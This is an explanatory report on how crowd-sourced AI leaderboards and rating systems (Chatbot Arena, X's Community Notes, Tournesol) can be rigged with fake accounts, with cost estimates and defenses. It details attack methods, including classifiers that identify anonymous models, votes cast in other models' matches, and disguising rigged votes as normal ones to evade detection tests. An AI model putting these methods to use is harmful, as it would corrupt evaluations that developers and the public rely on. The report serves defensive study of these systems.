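| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fifth to fourth | 47,703 | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fifth to first | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| GPT-4o, third to fourth | 77,509 | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| Llama 13B, 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

Among the top five models, six of the eight possible one-place moves took fewer than 1,000 votes. GPT-4o was the hardest to push down, probably because it had the most votes. Every honest vote on GPT-4o is evidence about the rank the attacker wants to change, whereas the honest ratings in the MIT experiments were unrelated to the attacker's target.

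An attacker must submit far more prompts than votes because the site picks the two models largely at random. With 129 models, each appears in about one match in 65, so the attack that took Claude from fifth to first required 66 prompts for every vote. This helps the defender because the site can limit prompts as well as votes, and because an account that submits 66 prompts for each vote looks unusual.

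An attacker would probably cast more votes than the table shows. In the simulation, the classifier was assumed to mistake 5% of other models' answers for the target's, which comes to about 20,000 false alarms over 206,000 matches with two answers each. The 3,127 votes are about 1.5% of the interactions, which is roughly how often the target would really appear, so the count seems to exclude false alarms. The extra votes would do little harm to the attack, since the team found that voting at random in other matches made no clear difference, but they would give the site many more votes to examine.

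### Votes on other models' matches

An attacker can raise a model's rank by voting in matchups that don't include it. If model A is just behind model B, a vote for model C against B lowers B's score and can put A ahead. If A has often beaten C, a vote for C against a fourth model can also help A, because it raises C's score and makes A's wins over C count for more.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who rigs every match by trying to recognize both models and then casting whichever vote helps the target model most. One version of the attack needs the site's past votes to work out which vote to cast, while another needs only the public scores.

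With 20,000 new votes, the attacker raised a model by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 for an attacker who voted only in the target's own matches. The target rose 5 or 6 places even when it never appeared in a match. Min and colleagues report that a few hundred votes can improve a model's rank, although the large jumps took thousands. Their votes correspond to interactions in Huang's study, where raising a model one place took 10,000 or more. Random matches lose most of their value as a defense because nearly every prompt leads to a useful vote.

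These results came from simulations in which the attacker knew the models' names. In a more realistic test with 25 models and a trained classifier, the two versions of the attack gained 5 and 3 places on average. The classifier also correctly identified 328 of 360 answers from the real site.

Later studies found simpler ways to rig the rankings. In *InterPol* (2026), an attacker who voted against higher-ranked rivals as well as for the target needed 22,200 interactions to move OpenAI's o3 from fifth to first, down from 45,800. In *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues tested a rule that needs hardly any calculation, in which the attacker votes for the target if it appears and otherwise for the worse model. On about 100,000 real votes covering 55 models, this raised some models by up to 15 places with at most 10,000 added votes. Gains of two or three places usually took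 fewer than 2,000.

Fleisig and colleagues trace the problem to the Borda count, an election method in which a candidate earns points for every rival that a voter ranks lower. Supporters of one candidate can help it by ranking its main rival below candidates they like even less. The Bradley-Terry model in effect ranks AI models the same way, so the attack does not depend on a mistake by one website.

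### Logins, limits and puzzles

Huang and colleagues consider requiring logins the most effective way to make accounts more expensive for attackers. A site could ask for an email address, a social media profile or a phone number. However, people may use the site differently if they are not anonymous, which would change what the ranking measures.

The team suggests using ordinary use, such as the median number of actions per user, as a starting point for each account's limit. A limit at the median itself would restrict nearly half of users. In the site's data, users cast an average of 3.5 votes each, so a limit of 10 would probably not affect most of them.

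The table shows the estimated cost of moving Claude from fifth place to first with Huang's method. Every row except the last includes $440 for preparation. Phone-verified accounts cost 29 cents each, as in the earlier budget, and each solved puzzle costs half a cent, the highest price that Ousat and colleagues found.

| Defense | What the attacker has to buy | Cost of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $440 |
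| Phone login without a limit | 1 account | $440 |
| Phone login, 10 prompts per account per day | 687 accounts, used for 30 days | $639 |
| Phone login, 10 prompts per account in total | 20,600 accounts | $6,414 |
| A puzzle before every vote | 3,127 solutions | $456 |
| A puzzle before every prompt | 206,000 solutions | $1,470 |
| A new prompt and a new classifier every time | 206,000 sets of answers | About $453,000 |

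A daily limit mostly slows the attacker down. A total limit is about 30 times as effective per account here, but it would eventually shut out the site's most loyal users. The puzzle works better before each prompt than before each vote, since the attacker submits many more prompts than votes, but honest visitors would then have to solve one before seeing any answers.

The defense in the last row may be weaker than it looks. Huang and colleagues propose rejecting prompts that someone has used before, or giving them less weight, so that an attacker has to collect new answers and train a new classifier each time. But Min and colleagues' classifier also recognized models from their answers to prompts it had not been trained on. Among 25 models, its first guess was right nearly 80% of the time. An attacker would have to train such a classifier only once, and a company can recognize its own models'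 answers by checking its records, without any classifier.

### Testing an account's votes

A site can also look for accounts whose votes differ from everyone else's. Huang and colleagues propose a likelihood test, which measures how probable an account's votes would be if they came from an ordinary user. Suppose an attacker wants to promote model M, and one of its accounts has voted five times:

| Match | The account's vote | Chance that an ordinary user votes the same way |
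|---|---|---|
| M against A | M | 20% |
| M against B | M | 25% |
| C against D | C | 70% |
| M against E | M | 10% |
| M against F | M | 40% |

The test treats the votes as independent and multiplies the chances, which gives a likelihood L of 0.0014. It then calculates

T = −2 × ln(L)

which is 13.1 here. A higher T means a less likely record. T also grows with the number of votes, so the site can't use one cutoff for everybody. Instead, it simulates many ordinary users voting in the same matches and counts how many have a T at least as high.

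Five matches have only 32 possible records, so the probability can be calculated exactly. Three of those records are at least as unlikely as this one, and their probabilities add up to 0.29%. The study flags an account when this total is below 1%, so it would flag this account.

The same threshold could flag up to 1% of honest users, and those with unusual preferences would be more at risk. For example, a person who writes only in Amharic may prefer models that most users rank low, and the test would compare that person with people who write in English.

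A careful attacker can pass the test by voting like everyone else in most matches. M appears in only about one match in 65, and in the others the attacker can vote for the model with the higher public ranking. One strange vote among 64 normal ones is not suspicious, and the disguise takes almost no extra effort because the attacker has already submitted the prompts. Huang and colleagues found that the test caught an attacker who voted at random in the other matches, but that one who followed the public ranking easily avoided detection.

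Min and colleagues got a similar result for their attack on every match. The test reliably detected the version that used past votes until the attacker cast about 20% of the votes normally. The detection rate then fell to 20%, while the attacker lost less than 15% of the gain in rank. The version that used only public scores was hard to detect even without this disguise.

They also tried two simpler defenses. One suspended accounts that gave the same response many times in a row, such as repeatedly declining to vote. It removed 80% of the gain from an attack that declined to vote whenever the target model was absent, even when accounts could repeat a response 100 times before being suspended. An attacker can avoid this defense by varying the responses.

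The other defense examined each vote separately, so it did not matter how many accounts the attacker had. It discarded a vote for the weaker model if the scores put the stronger model's chance of winning above a threshold. With a threshold of 70%, the attack on every match still gained 6 or 7 places instead of about 10, and with a threshold of 90% the filter made almost no difference. A serious drawback of the 70% threshold is that if 75% of people prefer one model, the filter discards the honest votes of the other 25%, which exaggerates the favorite's lead. The filter would also make it hard for a score that is too low to rise.

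None of these tests would reliably catch an attacker who votes honestly but chooses prompts that favor one model. Fleisig and colleagues point out that if a model is unusually good at Amharic, its supporters can write every prompt in Amharic and vote for the better answer, without needing to recognize the model. A site could limit how much each language or subject counts, but it would then have to decide how much each one should count.

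### Publishing a slightly wrong ranking

Huang and colleagues suggest a way to catch attackers who base their votes on the public ranking. The site would add a small random number to each model's score before publishing it and keep the true scores secret. The attackers' votes would then follow the errors in the published ranking, while ordinary users would still vote according to their own preferences.

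Suppose ordinary users prefer C to D 60% of the time, but the published scores imply that they prefer D 55% of the time. An ordinary user then votes for D with a probability of 0.40, and a copier with a probability of 0.55. The site divides the second number by the first:

0.55 ÷ 0.40 = 1.375

A vote for C is evidence against copying, with a ratio of 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75. The site multiplies these ratios over all of an account's votes. Ten votes for D in matches like this would be about 24 times as likely from a copier as from an ordinary user. If the site knows both sets of probabilities, no other test catches more copiers at the same rate of false alarms.

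More noise made copiers easier to catch in the team's simulations, but it also changed the order of the models more, which is a serious drawback for a site whose purpose is to publish an accurate order. Adding noise also conflicts with openness. Arena has published its ranking software and some of its votes so that outsiders can check the results, and an attacker could use the same material to estimate the true scores.

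An AI company that collects thumbs up and thumbs down doesn't have to publish how its users rate answers, so an attacker has to guess what normal ratings look like.

### What the site does now

In January 2025, Chatbot Arena already had bot protection from Cloudflare, limits on use and some detection of malicious users, and it was adding logins and Google's reCaptcha. Visitors can still use part of the site without an account, but they need one to choose a specific model or to use the image and video sections, according to a help page from Arena (2026), last updated in April. Those who sign up, with Google or an email address, get higher rate limits. Arena does not sell a way around the limits, so an attacker has to wait or open more accounts.

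The site has been adding filters since mid-2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026):

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Keeps only a limited number of votes on the most repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes |
| July 2025 | Discards conversations in which the user tries to find out a model's name, less than 4% of votes |
| September 2025 | Discards votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns |
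| January 2026 | Applies its filters more consistently, with minimal changes to the rankings |
| March 2026 | Lets only the person who wrote a prompt vote on the resulting videos |

The September filter sounds like the likelihood test, but Arena has not published the filter's threshold or how many votes it removes. Arena says the filter is meant to remove arbitrary votes, which are a problem even without an attacker. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) cites a finding by Zhao and colleagues that a model's rank can change by up to five places if 10% of votes are malicious or careless.

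In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from a new kind of match in order to collect more votes, which may also make rigging harder. The site had already begun turning 10% of ordinary chats, in which the user chooses a model, into matches between two random models. Users need an account for these chats and can't request a match, so an attacker would have to hold about ten conversations to get one. However, attackers can still use the old kind of match instead.

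New models are probably the easiest targets. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets a minimum of 1,000 votes before a model joins the ranking, and the site may show new models more often than others. An attacker would therefore have fewer honest votes to overcome and need fewer prompts to make the model appear for each vote, just when a high rank is most useful for publicity.

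The site's developers said in Huang's paper that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. People bet on which model will come first, and an anonymous bettor has claimed to have rigged the votes for profit. The site disputed the claim. Arena's changelog up to late October 2026 mentions no detected attack, but this is weak evidence that none has happened, because an attacker who copied the public ranking carefully would have left little to detect.

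## Account age and track record: Community Notes on X

Chatbot Arena lets almost anyone vote and then looks for suspicious votes. Community Notes, the fact-checking program on the social network X, admits only raters whose accounts are at least six months old, and it uses their past ratings to determine whether their later ones count.

A note is a sentence or two, usually with links to sources, that a contributor proposes to add to a misleading post. Other contributors rate it Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. X shows the note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, and most notes are never shown. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, counted 1.85 million notes and 126.9 million ratings up to January 2025, and only 7.9% of the notes had Helpful status. Meta, TikTok and Google now run similar programs.

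X publishes the code for Community Notes and, after 48 hours, the ratings, so researchers can run the real scoring system on real data. Nobody outside an AI company can do this with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Who may rate

In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a representative of X told Canadian members of Parliament that a contributor needs an account that is in good standing, is at least six months old, and has a verified phone number. X then admits applicants every week in a randomized process, so somebody with 100 eligible accounts can't be sure when all of them will be able to rate.

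The phone number has to come from a carrier that X trusts. When the program was called Birdwatch, contributors also couldn't use a number that another contributor was already using, according to its *Signing up* page. If X still enforces that rule, an attacker can't save money by spreading the cost of one SIM card over several raters. Maleki and colleagues found that kind of saving in the market for Google accounts.

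Meta's *Community Notes* sets the same six-month minimum but accepts two-factor authentication in place of a phone number. This is easier for people who don't want to share their number, but it may not raise the price of a fake account, because two-factor authentication can run on a free app.

### Earning a say

New contributors can rate notes but not write them. When Twitter (now X) introduced this system in 2022, each newcomer started with a Rating Impact score of zero and gained points by correctly identifying helpful and unhelpful notes. Newcomers could write notes once they reached five points. Writing several notes that others found unhelpful lowered the score and could temporarily lock the contributor out of writing.

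A separate score decides whether a person's ratings count fully. As Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* explained in 2024, X calculates it as

(s − 10h) ÷ t

Here t is the number of a person's ratings eligible for the calculation, and s is the number of those that matched the note's final status. The penalty, h, is the number of times the person rated a note Helpful that others overwhelmingly tagged as harassment or abuse. X scores notes in two rounds, and includes a person's ratings in the second only if their score is at least 0.66 and they have made at least ten ratings.

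Someone whose ratings matched in 21 of 30 cases has a score of 0.70 and qualifies. If that person also endorsed one abusive note, the score falls to (21 − 10) ÷ 30, or 0.37.

A rating counts toward a contributor's record only if it was made within the note's first 48 hours and before the note's status was known. Otherwise an attacker could build a perfect record in an afternoon by rating old notes to match their status.

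People can also lose their influence as raters by writing bad notes. At least five times as many of their notes must have ended up Helpful as Not Helpful. A person with four Helpful notes and one Not Helpful note out of ten fails this test, which seems harsh, although X says the test filters out only a small percentage of raters.

In effect, these rules give each contributor a weight of either 1 or 0. They measure agreement with the eventual verdict, so an honest contributor who often disagrees with it loses influence, just as a vandal does.

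### Why one side can't carry a note

X predicts each rating with the formula

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

where μ is the overall mean, iᵤ is the rater's leniency, iₙ is the note's quality, and fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. A Helpful rating is 1, Somewhat Helpful is 0.5 and Not Helpful is 0. To get Helpful status, a note needs a quality above 0.40.

The algorithm infers each person's viewpoint from the ratings and represents it as a number on a line. It searches for the set of numbers that best reproduces all the ratings, so people who like the same notes end up close together. In practice, the line usually corresponds to political left and right.

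The algorithm also penalizes large values for quality and viewpoint, to avoid reading too much into a few ratings. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the penalty as 0.15 times the square of the quality but only 0.03 times the square of the viewpoint. When either could explain why people like a note, the algorithm therefore strongly favors viewpoint as the explanation.

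Suppose μ and every rater's leniency are 0.17, the averages that Selvam and colleagues used. A Helpful rating then leaves 1 − 0.34 = 0.66 to be explained by quality and viewpoint, and a Not Helpful rating leaves 0 − 0.34 = −0.34. The table shows the best fit for ten raters, each far to the left (−1) or far to the right (+1), with their leniency and viewpoint held fixed.

| Raters | Ratings | Note's quality | Note's viewpoint | Above 0.40? |
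|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 on the right | All Helpful | 0.11 | 0.54 | No |
| 5 on each side | Right Helpful, left Not Helpful | 0.14 | 0.49 | No |
| 5 on each side | All Helpful | 0.57 | 0 | Yes |

When only the right has rated the note, the Helpful ratings could equally mean that the note is good or that it is right-wing, and the penalty favors the second explanation. The quality would stay at 0.11 even with a thousand more Helpful ratings from the right. The quality has to rise when both sides approve, because any viewpoint value that raised the predicted rating for one side would lower it for the other.

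If raters are split evenly between left and right and everyone on the right approves, a note's quality score passes 0.40 only if more than 60% of the left also approves. An attacker therefore needs accounts that appear to disagree with each other, whereas in a plain count of thumbs every additional fake account adds the same amount.

The formula discounts one-sided agreement less when the raters are moderate. Ten raters at 0.3, all slightly to the right, would give a note a quality of 0.41 by themselves. To address this, X separately requires at least four Helpful ratings from raters on each side of zero.

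### Manufacturing agreement

The algorithm infers an account's viewpoint only from its past ratings. Someone with several accounts can therefore have some rate like people on the left and others like people on the right, then have them all support the same note. The algorithm will treat this as agreement between the two sides. *Gaming Consensus* measures how well this tactic would work against the scoring formula, using only simulations. Five of the paper's seven authors work or have worked on Community Notes.

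In the simulation, 100 fake accounts rated 100 existing notes each and ended up with viewpoints spread between −0.4 and 0.4. Selvam and colleagues then took notes less than two weeks old, whose status could still change, and estimated each one's poisoning budget, the number of added ratings that would lift it over the threshold. The table shows how many notes needed fewer than ten added ratings.

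| Notes with a starting quality below | Fake accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Fake accounts between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (the cutoff for Not Helpful) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's main estimate is that up to 10.7% of notes below the median were vulnerable. This assumes that accounts can have any viewpoint from −1 to 1. The simulated accounts reached a narrower range, for which the figure is 7.0%. The attack works best on notes already close to the threshold, and a handful of ratings could not raise a clearly rejected note above it. The same method can also push a note that X is already showing back below the threshold.

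Selvam and colleagues also found that, oddly, a Not Helpful rating can raise a note's score. With the raters' numbers fixed, scoring a note amounts to drawing a straight line through its ratings, with viewpoint on the horizontal axis, and taking the line's height at zero as the score. If everyone who approved is clustered around −0.5, a single Not Helpful rating from someone at −1 tilts the line and can raise its height at zero.

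Faking agreement might be easier for the kettle manufacturer than for a political campaign, because people on the left and right presumably don't differ much about kettles. If an AI company scored feedback this way, fake accounts with ordinary, varied histories would already look like a broad cross-section of customers. The company would need a dimension that separates people who care about the brand from those who don't, but Selvam and colleagues warn that additional dimensions can pick up differences in humor or writing style instead.

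### Where the $30.50 comes from

The researchers estimated the price of manipulating one note with a formula much like the one from the Chatbot Arena study. The attacker needs ten ratings from ten accounts. Each account needs a phone number, at $3 a month on a cheap US prepaid plan. A rating takes ten seconds, which costs about 5 cents at California's minimum wage. Preparation costs almost nothing because the data are public. The total is

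10 × $3 + 10 × $0.05 + $0 = $30.50

The estimate does not include the work of making the accounts look politically varied. At 100 ratings per account, as in the simulation, the ten accounts would need 1,000 ratings, which would cost $50 at the same wage. The estimate also covers only one month of phone service, although accounts must be six months old before they can rate. Keeping ten phone numbers for those six months and one further month of rating would cost $210. With both corrections, the attack costs $260.50, which is still very little.

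The effect of X's other safeguards is harder to estimate. The formula in the simulation requires no minimum track record, but a real account that imitates a strong partisan must also match the final verdict about two thirds of the time. X looks for groups of accounts that keep rating the same notes, and can drop their ratings. It recalculates each note's quality without the most active 0.1% of raters, which catches accounts that an attacker uses too often. Since March 2025, X has also treated sudden bursts of ratings as a sign that a note may not keep its Helpful status. Every note waits at least 30 minutes before it appears, and a doubtful one can wait up to three hours, so honest raters have some time to respond.

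They can also respond afterwards, because a note that X shows to everybody attracts more ratings. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) describe how notes can lose their status as those ratings arrive. The $30.50 buys a short time above the threshold, which might be enough for a false claim on the eve of an election.

Other omissions make the estimate too high. The researchers added ratings one at a time, choosing the most effective one at each step, and a more thorough search might find a smaller set that works. An attacker could also make the accounts look like harsh raters, so that their positive ratings counted for more. The Cambridge index puts the price of a US verification code for X at about 8 cents, not $3, though it is unclear whether X would accept the phone number behind such a code as one from a trusted carrier.

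Automation could bring the 5 cents per rating close to zero. X already lets AI accounts write notes through an interface for software, and Community Notes has announced that one such account has written over 1,000 notes that people rated Helpful. Ratings have no such interface, so a fake rater would have to operate the app or website, as the survey-taking agents did.

### Asking raters at random

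X could make the attack harder by raising the 0.40 threshold or waiting for more ratings, but it would then show fewer notes and show them later. Notes are already slow to appear. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) describes a case study of two hurricanes in which only 10% of the sampled popular false claims received a visible note, after an average of 46 hours.

Selvam and colleagues instead recommended preventing attackers from choosing which notes they rate. Contributors can rate any note they find, but X also asks them to rate particular notes through notifications and a feed called Needs Your Help. X now calculates a second quality score for each note from only the ratings it requested. If that score differs too much from the ordinary one, the note does not get Helpful status.

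Suppose X asks a random 1% of raters about each note. An attacker who wants ten fake accounts in that sample needs about 1,000, because on average one in 100 will get the request. The phone numbers then cost $3,000 instead of $30. Even then, fewer than ten accounts would get the request in almost half of attempts. The 1% is the researchers' illustration, not a published setting.

This is unusually good for honest users because they can still rate whatever they like without showing identification, while an attack becomes more expensive as the number of raters grows. But X blocks a note only when the two scores differ by more than a set margin, so an attacker could still gain a little within that margin.

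Somebody may also already have 1,000 accounts. In August 2026, X announced that it had found a farm of 200,000 suspected fake accounts, about 200 of which had posted about US policy on AI and energy (Nitzberg, 2026, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*). Phone plans at $3 a month for each account would cost $600,000 a month, so the operator had probably found something cheaper. It is not known whether any of the accounts could rate notes.

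An AI company could also ask for feedback at random, as Arena does in some of its ordinary chats. In the earlier budget for 200 malicious ratings, the attacker spent $24 on prompting the model until it gave the unwanted answer. If the company counted feedback only on a random 1% of answers, the attacker would need about 46,500 attempts, which would cost about $2,300 at 5 cents each. The company would lose the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give unprompted, unless it kept those and used the random sample only as a check.

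### When a tenth of the crowd is dishonest

Ten accounts can threaten a single note, but Truong and colleagues studied how many dishonest raters it would take to break the whole system. Nobody knows the true quality of the notes on X, so the team simulated notes and raters with known quality, leniency and viewpoints. They generated ratings with the same kind of formula X uses, added some randomness, and ran X's published code on the results. Most of the simulated data sets had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and 1.84 million ratings, distributed like the real ones.

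The team measured four error rates. In an ideal test, in which 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes, they were low:

| Error rate | What it measures | Ideal test |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Share of helpful notes that stay hidden | 1.3% |
| Pollution | Share of published notes that are unhelpful | 7.0% |
| Infiltration | Share of unhelpful notes that get published | 2.7% |
| Waste | Share of hidden notes that are helpful | 0.5% |

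The threshold keeps out most bad notes but also hides many good ones. Real raters see only a few of the notes, and with realistic numbers of ratings, the algorithm hid at least 30% to 40% of helpful notes even though every rater was honest. It hid more than 80% of them when raters differed widely in leniency. When the notes themselves were highly polarized, almost 80% of the published notes were unhelpful. Infiltration and waste mostly stayed below 20%.

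The team then added dishonest raters who rated weak notes normally but reversed their ratings of good ones. When these raters made up about 12% of the total, every helpful note stayed hidden and every published note was unhelpful, even though the dishonest raters had not coordinated.

A group that targeted only one side's notes had to be larger, at about 20%, to hide all of that side's helpful notes while leaving the other side's alone. When raters were more polarized or chose notes by viewpoint, a group as small as 5% could hide nine in ten of the targeted notes. X might notice such a campaign, because the share of targeted notes published fell from about 20% to 1%.

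X uses track records to guard against dishonest raters, removing anyone whose ratings match the final verdict less than two thirds of the time. In a simulation, this worked while dishonest raters were few. Once they made up around 12% of raters, they began to change the verdicts. Their ratings then matched the final verdicts, so the filter stopped removing them.

On the real platform, which had 1.15 million raters in the June 2025 data, an attacker would have to add about 61,000 accounts to make up 5% of all raters and about 288,000 to make up 20%. Phone numbers would cost $182,000 a month for the smaller group and $865,000 a month for the larger. Fewer accounts might be enough if they were very active. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that a small, unusually polarized minority already supplies a disproportionate share of the ratings.

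These percentages, and therefore the exact tipping point, are uncertain because they depend on guesses about how good and how polarized the notes are. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that other settings would reproduce the real mix of ratings just as well. Their explanation of why the filter fails is more convincing, because any track record that measures agreement with the crowd is reliable only if the crowd is honest.

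Some raters on X, apparently real people, have coordinated their ratings. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers whose owner asked them to rate a note Not Helpful. About a day later the note had lost its Helpful status, though the appeal may not have been the cause, since notes also lose their status without any campaign. Researchers found at least 20 similar appeals on that channel and another. Rules about phone numbers and account age would not have stopped subscribers who were already contributors.

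### Account age as a weight

An AI company would struggle to copy X's use of contributors' track records. Many people rate the same note, but a chatbot's answer usually gets at most one rating, from the person who asked. The company therefore has no final verdict to compare that rating with, unless it groups similar answers together. Account age is much easier to use because the company already knows when each account was opened.

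X's rule is all or nothing. A company could instead let the weight of an account rise steadily over six months:

w = min(1, t ÷ 6)

where t is the account's age in months. An account has a weight of 0.5 after three months and full weight after six. If an attacker has to pay $3 a month for each account's phone number, holding 100 accounts until they reach full weight costs

100 × 6 × $3 = $1,800

An attacker in a hurry can get the same total weight for the same money by holding 600 accounts for one month, so the steady weight doesn't force anyone to wait. Squaring it, so that w = (t ÷ 6)², gives young accounts much less weight for the money. The table compares the options for an attacker who wants a total weight of 100, and shows the effect on the 2,000 honest users from the kettle example if 400 of them have accounts less than six months old, with ages spread evenly.

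| Weight before six months | Attack after one month | Attack after six months | Honest weight lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| t ÷ 6 | 600 accounts, $1,800 | 100 accounts, $1,800 | 10% |
| (t ÷ 6)² | 3,600 accounts, $10,800 | 100 accounts, $1,800 | 13% |
| 0, as on X | Impossible | 100 accounts, $1,800 | 20% |

The squared weight looks like the best compromise. It makes a quick attack six times as expensive as the steady weight does, and is only slightly worse for honest users. A patient attack costs at most $1,800 under any of the three weights.

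Reusing the accounts lowers the cost further. If the 100 accounts attack ten targets once they are old enough, the wait costs $180 per target, and with 100 targets it costs $18. The savings depend on how many accounts the company catches. If it closes ten after each campaign, aging their replacements costs $180 per campaign, and if it closes half, $900. A minimum age works much better alongside detection, because every account the company closes takes six months to replace.

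The $1,800 estimate also depends on the attacker having to keep paying for the phone numbers. If the company checks a number only once, the attacker can open 100 accounts, leave them alone, and rent the numbers for just the last month for $300. With 8-cent codes, the numbers would cost $8. To make old accounts expensive as well as slow to build, a company would have to reverify phone numbers periodically. This would slightly inconvenience most honest users, but it could lock out people who had changed their number.

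An attacker can avoid the wait by buying aged accounts, which sellers already offer, and will buy them whenever one costs less than the $18 it takes to hold an account for six months.

Honest newcomers have no such way around the rule. If an AI company launched its chatbot in a new country and copied X's cutoff, it would not count feedback from new customers there for six months, when it had the most to learn about how well the model handled their language. It could shorten the wait in that country, but that would give attackers a reason to open accounts there.

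## Trust scores as voting weights: Tournesol

If people whom a platform already trusts could vouch for newcomers, the newcomers' feedback could count without a six-month wait. Tournesol, a website run by a Swiss association, uses this kind of vouching. Its users pick two YouTube videos and say which one they would recommend more widely, on a scale from −10 to 10. Tournesol turns these comparisons into a public score for each video. Anyone can take part, but the weight of a person's comparisons depends on a trust score between 0 and 1. The trust score is based on the person's email address and other users' vouches, not on the age of the account.

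*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes the scoring system, which has run on the site since September 2023. An earlier design, in *Tournesol* (2022), already combined email domains with vouches.

### Where trust comes from

Users start with a trust of 1 if they confirm an email address at a domain where it is hard to get many addresses, and 0 otherwise. The World Health Organization's who.int would typically qualify, but Proton's proton.me would not, because anyone can open several accounts there.

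Users can then vouch for one another. Someone who vouches for n people gives each of them

0.8 × own trust ÷ (5 + n)

The 0.8 reduces trust with each step. The 5 acts as a built-in vouch for nobody, with the weight of five ordinary vouches. Without it, a second vouch would halve the value of the first, and people might hesitate to vouch for a newcomer. The 5 limits that drop to a change from 0.133 to 0.114. A user's trust is their starting trust plus the trust they receive from vouches, up to a maximum of 1.

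If a fully trusted user vouches for one friend, the friend gets a trust score of 0.133. If that friend vouches for one other person, that vouch passes on 0.018, and a vouch one step further passes on 0.002. A newcomer could reach full trust with vouches from eight fully trusted users who had vouched for nobody else.

### What one user can hand out

An attacker with some trust could vouch for any number of fake accounts. Hoang and colleagues proved a limit on how much this can achieve. Let t be the trust that a user would have without vouching for anyone, and β the fading factor. Removing all of this user's vouches changes everybody's trust, added together, by at most

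β ÷ (1 − β) × t

At β = 0.8 this is 4t. The accounts that the user vouches for receive at most 0.8t in total, the accounts that those accounts vouch for receive at most 0.64t, and so on, and 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … adds up to 4. This limit is the same however many fake accounts there are.

The table applies Tournesol's settings to an attacker who has one fully trusted account.

| Fake accounts | Their total trust if only the attacker vouches for them | Their total trust if they also vouch for one another |
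|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 3.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 3.90 |

Most of the gain comes from fake accounts vouching for one another. Tournesol could lower the limit from 4t to t by setting β to 0.5, but an honest newcomer would then get a trust score of 0.083 from a first vouch instead of 0.133.

The cap of 1 is as important as the fading, because it prevents any account from handing out more than 4 units of trust. Without it, a popular user with hundreds of vouches might have a trust of 50, and anyone who took over that account could hand out as much as 200.

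### Votes for people nobody vouched for

If trust were the only source of voting weight, unknown users would count for nothing, and Tournesol's users wanted them to count. Solidago therefore gives everyone who has rated a video at least a minimum weight. It sets this minimum so that the weight people receive beyond their own trust adds up to no more than

2 + 10% of the total trust of the video's raters

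Suppose trusted raters with a total trust of 20 have rated a video, and 1,000 unknown accounts then rate it too. The allowance is 2 + 2 = 4, so each unknown account gets a weight of 0.004. Together they hold a sixth of the total weight of 24, and 10,000 accounts would hold no more. If only three unknown accounts had joined the trusted raters, each could have a full vote, the maximum weight of 1, because the allowance would cover all three.

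An attacker can still dilute the votes of honest unknown users with nothing more than free fake accounts. Ten honest unknown users would have a weight of 0.4 each on this video, or 4 together. If 990 fake accounts join them, the ten drop to 0.004 each, or 0.04 together.

Comparisons that a user keeps private count half as much as public ones, because outsiders can't check them. Someone who fears retaliation for recommending a video that criticizes an employer or a government can therefore keep the comparison private only at half weight.

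The allowance for unknown accounts is largest relative to trusted users' weight when few trusted users have rated a video. If two fully trusted people have rated it, unknown accounts can have a total weight of 2.2 and outvote them.

### Limiting the pull of each vote

Solidago's next step, robust aggregation, limits the influence of those accounts' votes. It estimates each user's score for a video, then finds the overall score at which the users' pulls balance a pull back toward zero. A user's pull never exceeds the user's weight, however extreme their opinion, whereas in a weighted average one extreme opinion can move the result a long way. A user with weight w can therefore move the overall score by at most 0.1 × w.

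Tournesol displays an overall score x as

100x ÷ √(1 + x²)

and recommends a video only if the result is at least 20. Two users with full weight can raise x to at most 0.2, which gives 19.6, so a recommendation takes at least three. When no trusted user has rated a video, the allowance is also 2. Unknown accounts alone therefore can't get a video recommended, however many there are.

One trusted account is enough to change this. With 1,000 fake accounts that vouch for one another, it can have a combined weight of about 7.4, including the allowance, on a video that nobody else has rated. The limit on the displayed score is then 59, well above the threshold.

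The pull toward zero acts like a block of votes for the status quo. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) studies such votes in elections. In one example, two fake voters defeat a single honest one because two other honest voters stay home. Adding two virtual votes for the status quo reverses the result, but honest voters who want a change then need more support too. On Tournesol, the pull toward zero lowers the scores of good videos that only one or two people have found.

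The aggregation also favors broad agreement, as Community Notes does. Tournesol aims for a score near the lower end of users' opinions rather than the middle, so a video that most people like does better than one that half love and half hate.

### Why some accounts need a head start

Solidago's way of spreading trust descends from EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed for file-sharing networks plagued by fake files. Each computer rated the ones it had downloaded from. A computer's trust was the sum of the ratings it received, weighted by the trust of the computers that gave them:

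new trust = (1 − a) × trust received from others + a × starting trust

The network repeated this calculation until the numbers stopped changing. Only a few pre-trusted computers started with any trust. In simulations, EigenTrust greatly reduced the number of fake downloads, even when up to 70% of the computers worked together against the network.

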